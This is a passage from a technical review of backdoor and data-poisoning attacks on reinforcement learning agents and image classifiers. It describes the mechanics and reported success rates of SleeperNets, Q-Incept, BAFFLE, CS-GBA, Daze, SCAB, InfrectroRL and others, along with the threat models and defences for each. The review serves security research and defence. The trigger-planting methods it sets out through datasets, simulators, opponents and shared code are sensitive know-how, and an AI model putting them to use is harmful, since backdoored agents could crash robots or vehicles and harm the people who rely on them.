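This is enough to prove that a policy π that is optimal in the poisoned task is also optimal in the original. Suppose that some other policy were better than π in the original task. Its value in the poisoned task would be at least as high as in the original, whereas π has the same value in both. The other policy would then also beat π in the poisoned task, which contradicts the assumption that π is optimal there. (The published proof of the converse applies one inequality in the wrong direction, but the result still follows if one compares the original task's best policy with the poisoned task's best policy.)

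As in SleeperNets, the attacker has to correct the preceding reward. Here that means lowering it to cancel the bonus, and it can't go below L. If the preceding reward was r̂, the bonus can therefore be at most

(r̂ − L) / γ

With limits of 0 and 1 and a preceding reward of 0.5, the largest bonus is 0.5 / 0.99 ≈ 0.505. Lowering the preceding reward by 0.99 × 0.505 brings it to 0. By the same reasoning, the penalty for ignoring the trigger can be at most (U − r̂) / γ.

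The altered reward on the triggered step must also stay between L and U, a constraint that the proof of the first theorem leaves out. This constraint matters when rewards are rare. If the preceding reward and the good action's own reward are both 0, no bonus can be added, and the penalty can't lower the other action's reward below 0. Both actions in the example would then be worth 99, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the target action. The value of 100 assumes a full bonus of 1, which is possible in a starting state because there is no earlier reward to correct.

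The theory makes the same assumptions about the trigger and the trained agent as the theory behind SleeperNets. It also assumes the attacker knows the best action in every state. The agent must choose from a fixed list of actions. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues left Q-Incept out of their tests on robots with continuous actions because searching for the best action is much harder there.

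### From the theory to a working attack

A real attacker can't make the environment respond as if the agent had taken the best action, so Q-Incept looks for steps where the agent already chose well. The attacker trains a separate DQN on the agent's clean experience and uses it to estimate how good each recorded action was. The attack favours steps that were much better or much worse than average. On the good steps, it credits the outcome to the target action. On the bad steps, it adds the trigger but leaves the action unchanged, so the agent learns that ignoring the trigger leads to bad outcomes. The difference in outcomes in the edited record should therefore usually be larger than the gap between 100 and 99.

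The working version also sets rewards more crudely than the theory does. It gives the target action the highest reward seen so far and any other action the lowest, then corrects the preceding reward as far as the limits allow. This avoids the tie described above but loses the exact cancellation that the stealth theorem depends on. Rathbun and colleagues found that the cruder method raised attack success and left the agent's ordinary return about the same.

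Q-Incept requires more access than SleeperNets, because the attacker has to alter stored actions as well as observations and rewards. On most tasks, the attack changed the action on about half of the steps it poisoned, and on one task it did so on about 87%. A victim who kept a separate log of the actions sent to the environment could compare that log with the stored actions. Rewards can also be wrong even when they are within the limits. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues point out that a defender can often check rewards directly, since a reward is a single number and usually follows a fixed rule. A defender who recalculated each reward from the original states and actions should catch many of Q-Incept's changes, even though the range check would miss them all.

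The extra network also slows training. On one desktop machine, training on Q\*bert ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept, about 30% slower than the 1,038 under SleeperNets. The attacker could reduce this slowdown by training the extra network in parallel.

### Seven tasks under the same limits

Rathbun and colleagues compared Q-Incept with SleeperNets and TrojDRL on seven tasks, using agents trained with PPO. Four were Atari games. The others were Highway Merge, Safety Car and CAGE-2, in which the agent defends a simulated computer network and the target action is to do nothing. All three attacks had to keep their rewards between the lowest and highest genuine rewards seen so far. Each figure is an average over five training runs with different random seeds and 100 test episodes.

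| Task | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.06% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Q-Incept had the highest success rate on every task except Breakout, where it tied with SleeperNets, so Breakout is of little use for comparing attacks, even under reward limits. Without the trigger, agents poisoned by Q-Incept mostly played about as well as the other agents. On Highway Merge, their return was about 2% lower than under SleeperNets, but SleeperNets had hardly planted a backdoor there.

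The gaps depend heavily on the poisoning rate. On Frogger, lowering it from 0.3% to 0.1% raised SleeperNets from 0% to 45.9% and TrojDRL from 4.4% to 44.0%, while Q-Incept fell to 89.5%. On Pacman at 0.1%, Q-Incept reached 60.1%, against 42.7% for SleeperNets and 48.9% for TrojDRL, and results varied widely between runs. Someone who tested only at 0.1% would still rank Q-Incept first on both games, but would not conclude that the older attacks had almost completely failed on Frogger.

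Q-Incept also has a minimum poisoning rate. On Q\*bert, its success rate was 98.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.03% but only 21.1% at 0.01%. On CAGE-2, halving the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.5% reduced its success rate from 93.2% to about 30%. Raising the poisoning rate to 2% did not make the older attacks effective on that task. SleeperNets succeeded 1.9% of the time and TrojDRL 5.1%.

To find out which part of Q-Incept mattered, Rathbun and colleagues ran it on CAGE-2 without changing any stored actions. This version chose its steps in the same way and wrote the same extreme rewards, but its success rate stayed below 5%. This is strong evidence that Q-Incept's success on CAGE-2 depends mostly on the false actions. The researchers didn't report the same test on the other tasks, and the false actions can hardly matter much on Breakout, since both older attacks succeed there without them.

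Against Q\*bert agents trained with DQN, Q-Incept reached 92.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. For this test, the attacker altered records each time the agent drew them from its replay memory, because a record poisoned early in training can become outdated as the agent improves, and DQN may reuse it long afterwards.

### Why SleeperNets fell from 100% to 1.5%

The result that matters most for a common benchmark is the one on Highway Merge. SleeperNets reached 100% there in its own paper and 1.5% in the Q-Incept paper, although the second test gave it 20 times as much poison. TrojDRL fell from 57.2% to 1.2%. The task, the target action and the victim's training algorithm were the same. However, reward limits were not the only thing that changed:

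| Setting on Highway Merge | 2024 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward limits | None | Range of genuine rewards seen so far |
| Poisoning rate | 0.5% | 10% |
| Training runs | 3 | 5 |
| SleeperNets bonus and penalty, c | Up to 40 | 1 |
| Share of future value subtracted, α | Apparently none | All |
| Choice of SleeperNets settings | Best of several | One |
| TrojDRL overwrites actions | No | Yes |

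The settings for SleeperNets may have exaggerated its fall. Rathbun and colleagues chose them to change the rewards as much as possible, but most of that change is downwards. Suppose the rewards remaining after a step are worth 10 and γ is 0.99. SleeperNets calculates 1 − 9.9 = −8.9 for the target action and −1 − 9.9 = −10.9 for any other. If the limits are 0 and 1, both rewards become 0, and the agent can't learn from them which action the attacker wants. A plain bonus and penalty, which apparently produced the 100% in the earlier paper, would have kept the two rewards different.

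TrojDRL gives better evidence about the effect of the reward limits. With c set to 100, it always gave the target action the highest allowed reward and every other action the lowest, yet it reached only 1.2% on Highway Merge. So the limits probably defeat simple reward changes on this task. But the 1.5% is weaker evidence of how a version of SleeperNets designed for limited rewards would do.

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* provides a closer comparison. In it, Rathbun and colleagues tested the older attacks on the same four Atari games, apparently without reward limits. They used the same target actions, five training runs and a poisoning rate of 0.3%. SleeperNets reached 100% on all four games, whereas under the limits it reached 0% on Frogger and 11.3% on Pacman. TrojDRL reached 95.7% on Frogger and 98.6% on Pacman, compared with 4.4% and 13.5% under the limits.

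Even here, the attacks used different values of c, and some of the numbers may come from an earlier paper. TrojDRL's 88.2% on Q\*bert and 98.5% on Breakout match figures in the *SleeperNets* paper, including the standard deviations, where Rathbun and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 0.03% and three runs. The *SleeperNets* paper didn't cover Frogger or Pacman, so TrojDRL's figures for those games don't have this problem. They are the best available evidence that reward limits alone can make a nearly perfect attack nearly useless.

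Two papers can also use the same name for different attacks. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that control mobile radio networks, uses adapted versions of TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept. Its TrojDRL puts the trigger on every step of half the training episodes, whereas the original needed to alter only 0.025% of steps. Its Q-Incept adds invented records to the replay memory instead of relabelling real ones. A defence that stops these versions might not stop the originals.

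### Why some tasks are hard to poison

As in the earlier tests of SleeperNets, the order of the tasks roughly follows how much damage one wrong action does, and Breakout is again the task where it does the least. In Safety Car, the car accelerates weakly, so one burst of acceleration may not matter much. In Frogger, one move down at the wrong moment can end in immediate failure. Rathbun and colleagues suggested these explanations after seeing the results, but the explanations fit the inequality above, because a limited bonus is less able to make up for an action that destroys more future reward.

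Highway Merge is hard to attack for several reasons. A crash ends the episode, and because every reward is positive, the agent loses the reward it would have earned on the remaining steps. The attacker can't write a negative reward to punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. Training also lasts only 100,000 steps, compared with 10 to 40 million for the Atari games, so the attacker's own network has little time to learn which actions are good.

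CAGE-2 is harder to explain. Rathbun and colleagues suspect it is partly because there are many possible actions and doing nothing is always a poor choice. With many actions, an agent will rarely try the target action on its own. This would hurt the older attacks more than Q-Incept, which can write the target action into the record even if the agent never took it.

These differences suggest that a designer could make a task harder to poison by changing its rewards and its rules for ending an episode. Rathbun and colleagues raise this possibility, but another of their experiments suggests that such changes might not be enough. When they gave the Q-Incept attacker a network fully trained on Highway Merge before the victim's training began, the attack's success rate rose from 61.6% to 93.4%. Like the BadRL attacker, this one needs access to the victim's task in advance, but anyone can download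 the Highway Merge simulator.

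## Attacks through datasets, simulators, partner agents and shared code

TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept all require access to the victim's training machine. Attackers who supply a dataset, a simulator, a practice opponent, a software library or a finished policy don't have to break into that machine, but what they can do depends on which of these they supply.

### Poisoned datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from recorded experience. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who edits the recordings before others download them and doesn't know which algorithm the victim will use.

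BAFFLE aims to make the agent do badly whenever it sees the trigger. The worst action differs from state to state, so the attack has no single target action. To choose bad actions, Gong and colleagues trained a second agent on the same data to get the lowest return it could. In the poisoned records, they added the trigger, replaced the action with the one the second agent would choose, and attached a high reward. Just lowering the rewards of good actions in triggered records wouldn't be enough, because that teaches the agent what to avoid but not which bad action to take. Searching the dataset for poorly rewarded actions doesn't work well either, since most datasets come from fairly competent agents.

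They tested nine offline algorithms on three simulated robots and a simulated driving task, with a poisoning rate of 10%. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents did 3.4% worse on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 steps in a row, about 5% of an episode, returns fell by 63.2%, 53.9% and 64.7% on the robot tasks and by 47.4% on the driving task. The trigger did more harm over 20 steps in a row than over 20 steps scattered through the episode. Further training on clean data barely helped, changing the agents' performance under the trigger by between −0.9% and 8.1%.

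A poisoning rate of 10% is 400 times the rate TrojDRL used. A rate this high may not matter to an attacker who publishes a new dataset, since nobody has a clean copy to compare it with, but it would matter to one who tampers with a well-known dataset.

In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) halved the poisoning rate to 5% and targeted algorithms that are cautious by design. An offline agent can't test whether an action is as good as it seems, so one such algorithm, CQL, lowers the estimated value of actions unlike those in the data. Another, BCQ, only lets the agent choose actions similar to the recorded ones. This caution can weaken BAFFLE, because the algorithm may discount an unusual action however high its false reward.

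CS-GBA therefore uses harmful actions that stay close to the recorded ones. Its trigger is a single sensor reading whose value is normal on its own but doesn't fit the other readings. The false rewards stay within the range of the genuine ones, so the range check from the previous section would miss them. The attacker alters the records whose outcomes a trained value network predicts least accurately, because these have the most influence on what the victim learns.

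The table shows the returns of agents trained with CQL on three simulated robots.

| Task | Attack | No trigger | Trigger every 20 steps | Trigger every 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | BAFFLE (10%) | 3,402 | 3,234 | 1,336 |
| Walker2d | CS-GBA (5%) | 3,430 | 3,166 | 452 |
| HalfCheetah | BAFFLE (10%) | 4,695 | 3,814 | 2,944 |
| HalfCheetah | CS-GBA (5%) | 4,726 | 3,669 | 2,873 |
| Hopper | BAFFLE (10%) | 951 | 286 | 29 |
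| Hopper | CS-GBA (5%) | 1,941 | 1,377 | 33 |

Which records were poisoned made a big difference on Walker2d. When the trigger appeared every 10 steps, an agent trained under the full CS-GBA attack scored 452, while one trained on the same number of randomly chosen poisoned records scored 2,972. The damage also depended heavily on how often the trigger appeared. When it appeared every 20 steps, CS-GBA cut the Walker2d return by only 8%.

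On Hopper, the agent poisoned by BAFFLE scored 951 without the trigger. An unpoisoned agent scores about 2,000, so an owner would probably notice the difference. Showing the trigger at 20-step intervals cut the return by 70% from that lower starting point, compared with a 29% cut for CS-GBA. Zhao and colleagues measured only returns, so their results don't show how often the agent took the intended action. They also didn't test how an unpoisoned agent responds to the false sensor reading used as the trigger, so some of the damage may come from the reading rather than the backdoor.

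### Making a chosen policy optimal

Triggerless poisoning of agents has a longer theoretical history. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, considered an attacker who wants the victim to learn a particular policy, π†, and to follow it everywhere. The attacker may change only the rewards in a stored dataset, and wants to change them as little as possible:

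minimise ‖r − r⁰‖

subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

r⁰ is the original rewards and r the altered ones. Q is the expected return that the victim would calculate from the altered data, and the margin ε ensures that the chosen policy beats every alternative rather than tying with one.

Their simplest example has two states. In each, the agent can stay, which earns 1, or move to the other state, which earns 0. With γ = 0.9, always staying is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to move every time, with a margin of 1. If moving earns y and staying earns x, then an agent that always moves expects 10y, and one that stays once first expects x + 9y. The attacker needs

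10y ≥ x + 9y + 1, which means y ≥ x + 1

The optimal solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the attacker swaps the two rewards. Moving is then worth 10 and staying is worth 9.

Ma and colleagues proved that such an attack always exists against a victim that keeps a table of estimates, provided every action appears at least once in every state. They also proved that the largest change to any single reward, in the cheapest attack of this kind, lies between

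½(1 − γ)Δ and ½(1 + γ)Δ

where Δ is the greatest amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best alternative in any state, plus the margin. In the example, Δ is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, so the bounds are 0.1 and 1.9, and the actual change is 1. The attacker can therefore estimate the cost from the clean data before starting. The proof assumes that the attacker can write any reward, so it doesn't carry over to tasks with reward limits.

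An attacker can also leave the rewards alone and change where actions lead. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, compared the two methods for agents that maximise their average reward per step. They found that changing the rewards can always make the chosen policy optimal, but changing the transitions sometimes can't. In the two-state example, moving always earns 0 and staying always earns 1, so moving would remain the worse choice wherever the actions led. At the crossing from the first section, however, the attacker could make crashes rarer. If accelerating leads to a crash with probability p and to a safe crossing otherwise, it is worth

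1 + 0.9 × (10 − 110p) = 10 − 99p

Waiting is worth 9, so the agent would learn to accelerate if a crash followed less than about 1% of the time.

Comparing the chosen policy with every other policy would be impractical, since a task with just 10 states and 4 actions has over a million policies. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check policies that differ from the chosen one in a single state, which leaves 30 in this example. They also extended the attack to agents that learn by acting, and showed that the share of steps on which the agent departs from the chosen policy can shrink towards zero. A follow-up, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), covers attackers who manipulate both rewards and transitions. In the original analysis, the attacker has to know all the rewards and transition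 probabilities, which is realistic for a small textbook problem but not for most robots.

Certified defences also exist for stored datasets. COPA, published in 2022, splits the recorded episodes into parts, trains a policy on each part and lets the policies vote on every action. An altered episode can affect only the policy trained on its part. If 40 of 50 policies vote to wait and 10 vote to accelerate, an attacker has to switch at least 15 votes from waiting to accelerating to force a tie, so altering 14 episodes can't change the outcome. This guarantee is useful against a few altered episodes, but it would not help against BAFFLE, which spreads its changes over 10% of the data and would reach every part.

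### A simulator that scrambles the agent's actions

The malicious developer in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* also changes what happens in the simulation rather than the rewards, but doesn't need to know the victim's task. Rathbun and colleagues call the attack Daze. On a small share of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation. If the agent takes the target action, the simulator discards that action, removes the trigger and lets the agent choose again. If the agent takes any other action, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for the next few steps.

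Random actions do badly at almost any task, so the victim's own reward code gives the agent low rewards for ignoring the trigger. At the crossing, a random choice between waiting and accelerating has an expected value of (9 − 89) / 2 = −40, while taking the target action keeps the crossing's usual value of 9. The agent learns to accelerate when it sees the trigger because this never caused a crash in training.

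Rathbun and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal in the poisoned simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger is present, and is also optimal in the original task. The second part follows almost directly from the first, because an agent that always takes the target action when triggered never has its actions scrambled, so apart from the trigger it faces the original task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never optimal. In practice, it is probably enough that the agent sometimes reaches a state where random actions do harm.

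The next table gives attack success rates in simulation, averaged over five training runs. An attack counted as successful if every component of the agent's action was within 0.2 of the target. The last column compares the returns of agents poisoned by Daze with those of clean agents.

| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Return, Daze / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 / 1,736 |
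| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 / 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 / −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 / 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 / 441 |

Daze was the only attack to pass 90% on every task. The older attacks had more access but were designed for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. Rathbun and colleagues used a simple adaptation to continuous actions, and acknowledge that the older attacks may need a better one. On four Atari games, where agents do choose from a fixed list, Daze reached 97.6% to 99.9% and had no clear lead over the older attacks. The trigger on the first three tasks in the table was also artificial, an extra number added to the agent's observation. Intersection and Waiter used triggers that a depth camera could see.

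The researchers then ran policies from those last two tasks on physical robots, using a wheeled Turtlebot2 for the crossing and a Fetch robot to carry a ball to a table. When the trigger was present, the Fetch turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The percentages in the results table all come from simulation. The hardware evidence consists of demonstrations and a record of the Turtlebot's speeds in two runs, so it shows that a backdoor can transfer to a real robot but not how reliably.

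A victim might struggle to spot Daze during training. Engineers often randomise a simulator's appearance and physics so that the policy will work in the real world, and a few scrambled actions could look like part of that randomisation. Defences that compare suspicious behaviour with clean data don't help if the simulator is the victim's only source of data. Rathbun and colleagues recommend using simulators whose code the victim can inspect.

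### Opponents that carry the trigger

In games with several players, an opponent's behaviour can serve as the trigger. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in four simulated contests, including sumo wrestling and a race to a finish line. The attack, usually written BackdooRL, requires extensive access to training, because the attacker trains the entire policy before handing it over. But the attacker only has to play against the finished agent to set off the backdoor.

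Wang and colleagues trained one agent to win and another to lose as fast as possible. They recorded some games in which the winning agent played normally, and others in which the losing agent took over after the opponent had stood still for a while. They then trained a single network to imitate both kinds of game. The network needed memory because it had to keep losing after the opponent started moving again.

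The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points. The largest fall, from 47.1% to 9.9%, came in a race between two humanoid robots. But the victim also lost that race less often, 20.8% of the time instead of 52.2%, because most games ended in a tie. The backdoor would therefore be useful for stopping the victim from winning, but of little use to an attacker who wanted to win. In the sumo contest, the poisoned agent won less often than a normal agent even without the trigger (28.1% compared with 35.5%).

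Liu and colleagues presented SCAB, a supply-chain attack in which the attacker does not need to train the victim's policy, at ICML in 2026. The attacker supplies only a practice opponent, and the victim trains against it with any algorithm and network they choose. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* studied training-time attacks through a second agent's policy in 2023, but SCAB uses the second agent to plant a backdoor.

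Most of the time, the opponent plays to win. Occasionally it gives the trigger by standing still for four steps, then infers the victim's next moves from what it can see. If the victim responds with the right sequence of four actions, the opponent plays badly until the victim has gained a set amount of reward. Otherwise it goes back to trying to win. The victim's own algorithm learns to respond to the trigger because doing so does lead to higher rewards during training.

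Liu and colleagues tested SCAB on three two-player Atari games with PPO and DQN. They used two kinds of network, one that sees only the ten latest frames and an LSTM that also has a longer memory. The table shows how often a trigger led to the full sequence of actions.

| Game | PPO, ten frames | DQN, ten frames | PPO, LSTM | DQN, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 31.4% | 48.0% | 39.0% |
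| Boxing | 35.0% | 33.8% | 91.3% | 86.5% |
| Surround | 67.3% | 53.4% | 83.2% | 84.4% |

The headline figure of over 90% applies to one of the twelve combinations, and in half of them the trigger failed more often than it worked. Networks with a memory were more vulnerable, probably because the reward for obeying the trigger arrives some time after the action. The game also mattered, because an agent can do well at Pong while mostly ignoring its opponent, which isn't possible in boxing.

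The drop of over 80% in returns also depends on frequent triggers. On Boxing with PPO and an LSTM, the victim's average return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger, but only to 75.1 when it spent 5%. The 3% poisoning rate is how often the opponent injects a trigger in training, and apparently excludes the steps on which it then plays to lose.

Even so, SCAB was only slightly less successful on that version of Boxing than attacks that have more access, with TrojDRL reaching 99.1% and BackdooRL 93.6%. Retraining against normal opponents for 128,000 steps reduced SCAB's success rate on Surround from 83.2% to 69.5%, but the trigger could still cut the victim's return by two thirds. A victim might do better by inspecting the opponent before training. Liu and colleagues concede that the malicious opponent has to track its own rewards and switch between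 several behaviours, which takes code that an ordinary neural network wouldn't need.

### Shared code and finished policies

Vyas and colleagues (AAAI 2026) tested their two attacks on six Atari games. The first, TrojanentRL, requires the victim to install a modified rollout buffer. It reached success rates of 97% to 100% on Pong, Seaquest and Beam Rider, but only 23% to 31% on Breakout, Q\*bert and Space Invaders. TrojDRL did about as badly on those three games when they ran it themselves. The modified buffer changes observations and rewards much as TrojDRL does, so it probably has the same weaknesses.

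Vyas and colleagues describe this attacker as having far fewer privileges than earlier ones. This is true of gaining access, because the victim installs the code voluntarily. But once installed, the buffer handles every observation, action and reward, so it has about as much power over the training data as an intruder would.

The second attack, InfrectroRL, requires the attacker to edit the weights of a finished policy and get the victim to download it. When the trigger was present, the agent took the target action at least 99% of the time on all six games, and its score fell by 73% to 100%. Without the trigger, the edited policies kept 85% to 100% of a clean agent's performance, with the worst result on Q\*bert. Two existing defences, BIRD and SHINE, largely failed to restore the agent's score. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent with TrojDRL's backdoor averaged 20.9 under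 SHINE, while one with InfrectroRL's averaged −20.4.

### A printed patch on the floor

An attacker who controls some of the pixels on an Atari screen controls part of the agent's only input. A robot usually has several sensors. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, a TurtleBot3 robot steered around obstacles using a camera and a LiDAR scanner, which measures distances with a laser. The attacker's printed patch lay on the floor and affected only the camera image.

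This makes a fixed trigger less reliable. The policy receives the picture and the distances together, and the robot may meet the same patch near a wall or in an open space. A policy that learned to react to the patch in some of these combinations may not react in others. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* therefore trained the policy on many patches from an image generator, so that it would respond to a family of patterns. It also varied the patches' size, angle and brightness to imitate real camera images.

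On the physical robot, with a policy trained by PPO, the attack succeeded 83.5% of the time. BadRL reached 57.0%, TrojDRL 34.5% and SleeperNets 21.3%. Without the patch, the poisoned robot reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, close to the clean robot's 91.1%. Replacing the varied patches with a single fixed one lowered the attack's success rate to 43.4%, and leaving out the changes in size and lighting lowered it to 56.7%.

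These are strong results for a physical test, and they suggest that success rates on Atari are poor predictors of success on robots. SleeperNets reached 100% on all six tasks in its own paper. But *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* doesn't include a robot with only a camera, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the LiDAR readings and how much from ordinary problems such as glare and viewing angle.

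The method also gives the attacker more power than the stated threat model allows. The attacker is supposed to alter only 5% of the training data and leave the rewards alone, but the published procedure updates the victim's policy directly towards the attacker's chosen behaviour. Someone who can do that controls the training itself, so the experiment doesn't show that poisoned data alone would achieve 83.5%.

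### How realistic are these attackers?

The papers on these attacks generally present their threat models as more realistic than the older ones. This is mostly right for the training stage, because publishing a dataset is easier than planting malware on a company's training machine. BackdooRL and the TurtleBot3 attack are exceptions, since both require control of the training process.

The attacker also has to show the trigger to the finished agent, and some of the newer attacks make this no easier. CS-GBA's trigger is a false reading from one of the robot's own sensors, and an attacker who can falsify sensor readings could perhaps make the robot fall without any backdoor. The Atari triggers of Vyas and colleagues require control of pixels on the screen. BackdooRL and SCAB have the most convincing triggers, because any opponent can stand still for a few steps. Placing a patch on the floor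 is nearly as easy.

Most of the evidence comes from simulation. Researchers have tested BAFFLE, CS-GBA, BackdooRL, SCAB and both attacks by Vyas and colleagues only on simulated robots, simulated driving or games. Daze and the printed patch have worked on physical robots, but researchers have measured the success rate on such robots only for the patch, in one indoor navigation task.

It is also unclear how many people train agents against downloaded opponents, and so would be exposed to this attack. Liu and colleagues point out that people have downloaded models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face more than 2.6 billion times, and cite audits that found exploitable weaknesses in over 40% of externally sourced models. These figures show that people readily reuse other people's models, but not how many use them as training opponents.

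Attackers have compromised shared software. Vyas and colleagues cite torchtriton, a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They also cite CVE-2024-3094, a backdoor in a compression tool used on many Linux systems, and AIJacking, a weakness that let outsiders take over the old names of renamed projects on Hugging Face. None of these involved a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent, and no real incident of that kind appears to be publicly known.

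## The 2021 image benchmark: poisoning attacks under the same conditions

Researchers who poison image classifiers found several years earlier that they could not compare their results. By 2020, they had published many attacks with high success rates, but each team had picked its own networks, datasets and training methods, so nobody could say which attack was strongest. Schwarzschild and colleagues presented a common test at ICML in 2021. They first changed the conditions of older experiments one at a time to see how much the results depended on them, and then set the same conditions for every attack. The classifiers are small and old by current standards, so the success rates are a poor guide to today's systems, but how the rates changed with the conditions is still instructive.

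### Six attacks that leave the labels alone

The benchmark covers six attacks. All of them are "clean-label", meaning the attacker slightly changes some training images but can't change their labels. (The *BadNets* attacker could change both.) Four are triggerless, and each is aimed at a single photograph, called the target. The other two plant a backdoor that a small patch activates in any image of a chosen class.

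Most of these attacks work on an image's features, the numbers a network computes from the image and passes to its last layer, which chooses a class.

- Feature collision gives each poisoned image nearly the same features as the target, so a classifier that learns the poisoned image's label gives the target that label too.
- Convex polytope surrounds the target with several poisoned images, so that the target's features lie somewhere between theirs.
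- Bullseye Polytope does the same but puts the target in the middle.
- Witches' Brew makes the poisoned images push the network's weights in the direction that a mislabelled copy of the target would.
- The clean-label backdoor distorts images so that their real content is harder to recognise, then adds the patch, which the network learns to rely on instead.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor gives ordinary-looking images the features of patched ones, so the patch never appears in the training data.

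*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) explains why the centre is the best place for the target. Suppose the last layer gives three poisoned images scores of 2, 4 and 6 for the attacker's class, and chooses that class whenever the score is positive. The layer is linear, so any weighted average of the three images' features gets the same weighted average of their scores. That average lies between 2 and 6, so a target between the poisoned images also gets a positive score. Convex polytope stops as soon as the target is just inside the group, so the target may fall outside it in a slightly different network. Equal weights put the target at the centre, where it scores 4 and is less likely to fall outside the group when the network changes.

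*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack designed for a victim who trains a whole network from scratch. The other triggerless attacks suit a victim who downloads a pretrained network and trains only its last layer, because the features then stay as the attacker computed them. Training from scratch produces new features, under which the poisoned images may no longer lie near the target. Witches' Brew accounts for the weights of every layer, so it depends less on one fixed set of features.

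### One change at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues rebuilt the main experiment from four of the original papers and ran each one 100 times with random targets and classes. The first row of the table gives the baseline success rates, and each remaining row gives the rates after a single change.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
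|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Ordinary optimiser and augmentation | 51% | 19% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Separate data for pre-training | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Target image flipped | 7% | 40% | – | – |

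Two of the high figures, convex polytope's 88% on ResNet-18 and the clean-label backdoor's 86% against an unknown network, just repeat the baselines because the original experiments already met those conditions, so they are not signs of robustness.

The second row uses only standard training practices. The original tests of feature collision and convex polytope used Adam as the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, although most people who trained image classifiers at the time used stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Augmentation randomly crops and flips the training images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept Adam but added augmentation and normalised the pixel values, feature collision fell to 42% and convex polytope to 37%. With SGD as well, feature collision was at 51%, but the difference from 42% could be due to chance. Convex polytope weakened further, though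 it is unclear by how much, because the main text gives 19.09%, which 100 trials can't produce, and the appendix gives 12%.

The choice of network mattered even more for feature collision. It fell from 92% to 4% when ResNet-18 replaced a variant of AlexNet, an older design that few people would still have used. The attack also relied on changing images so much that one poisoned "cat" was unrecognisable, which hardly fits the description "clean-label". Under the limit on pixel changes, it succeeded only 7% of the time. (The hidden-trigger backdoor's drop to 59% in the same row may not be real, because the appendix contradicts itself about that attack's original limit.)

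Feature collision failed 93% of the time when the target image was mirrored. Mirroring is a mild test of whether a triggerless attack would work on a physical object. An attacker who wants a classifier to miss a particular car has to craft the poison from a photograph, and the deployed camera will never see exactly the same picture.

A backdoor's success depends on its patch rather than on one exact photograph. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 20% of the time with a 3×3-pixel patch, 33% with a 5×5 patch and 69% with an 8×8 patch. The pattern can matter as much as the size. When the clean-label backdoor kept its usual patch size but used the hidden-trigger attack's pattern, its success rate fell from 86% to 2%.

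Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticise the original papers for running too few trials (30 for feature collision, 50 for convex polytope and only ten for the hidden-trigger backdoor on CIFAR-10) and for testing the first two attacks mostly on hand-picked pairs of classes. They are right about the small samples, but the hand-picked pairs did not inflate the success rates, at least in these experiments. Feature collision reached 80% on its original pair and 92% on random ones, and convex polytope reached 83% and 88%. More realistic conditions did not always weaken an attack either, since convex polytope rose to 100% when the victim's network came from separate data. Results on agents also depend on test conditions, as SleeperNets' fall on Highway Merge showed.

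### Why a percentage is a poor measure of budget

Papers on image poisoning usually state the attacker's budget as the poisoning rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether this makes attacks comparable by keeping the rate at 1% and varying the size of the training set.

| Poisoned images out of all training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
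|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 of 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 200 of 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 500 of 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

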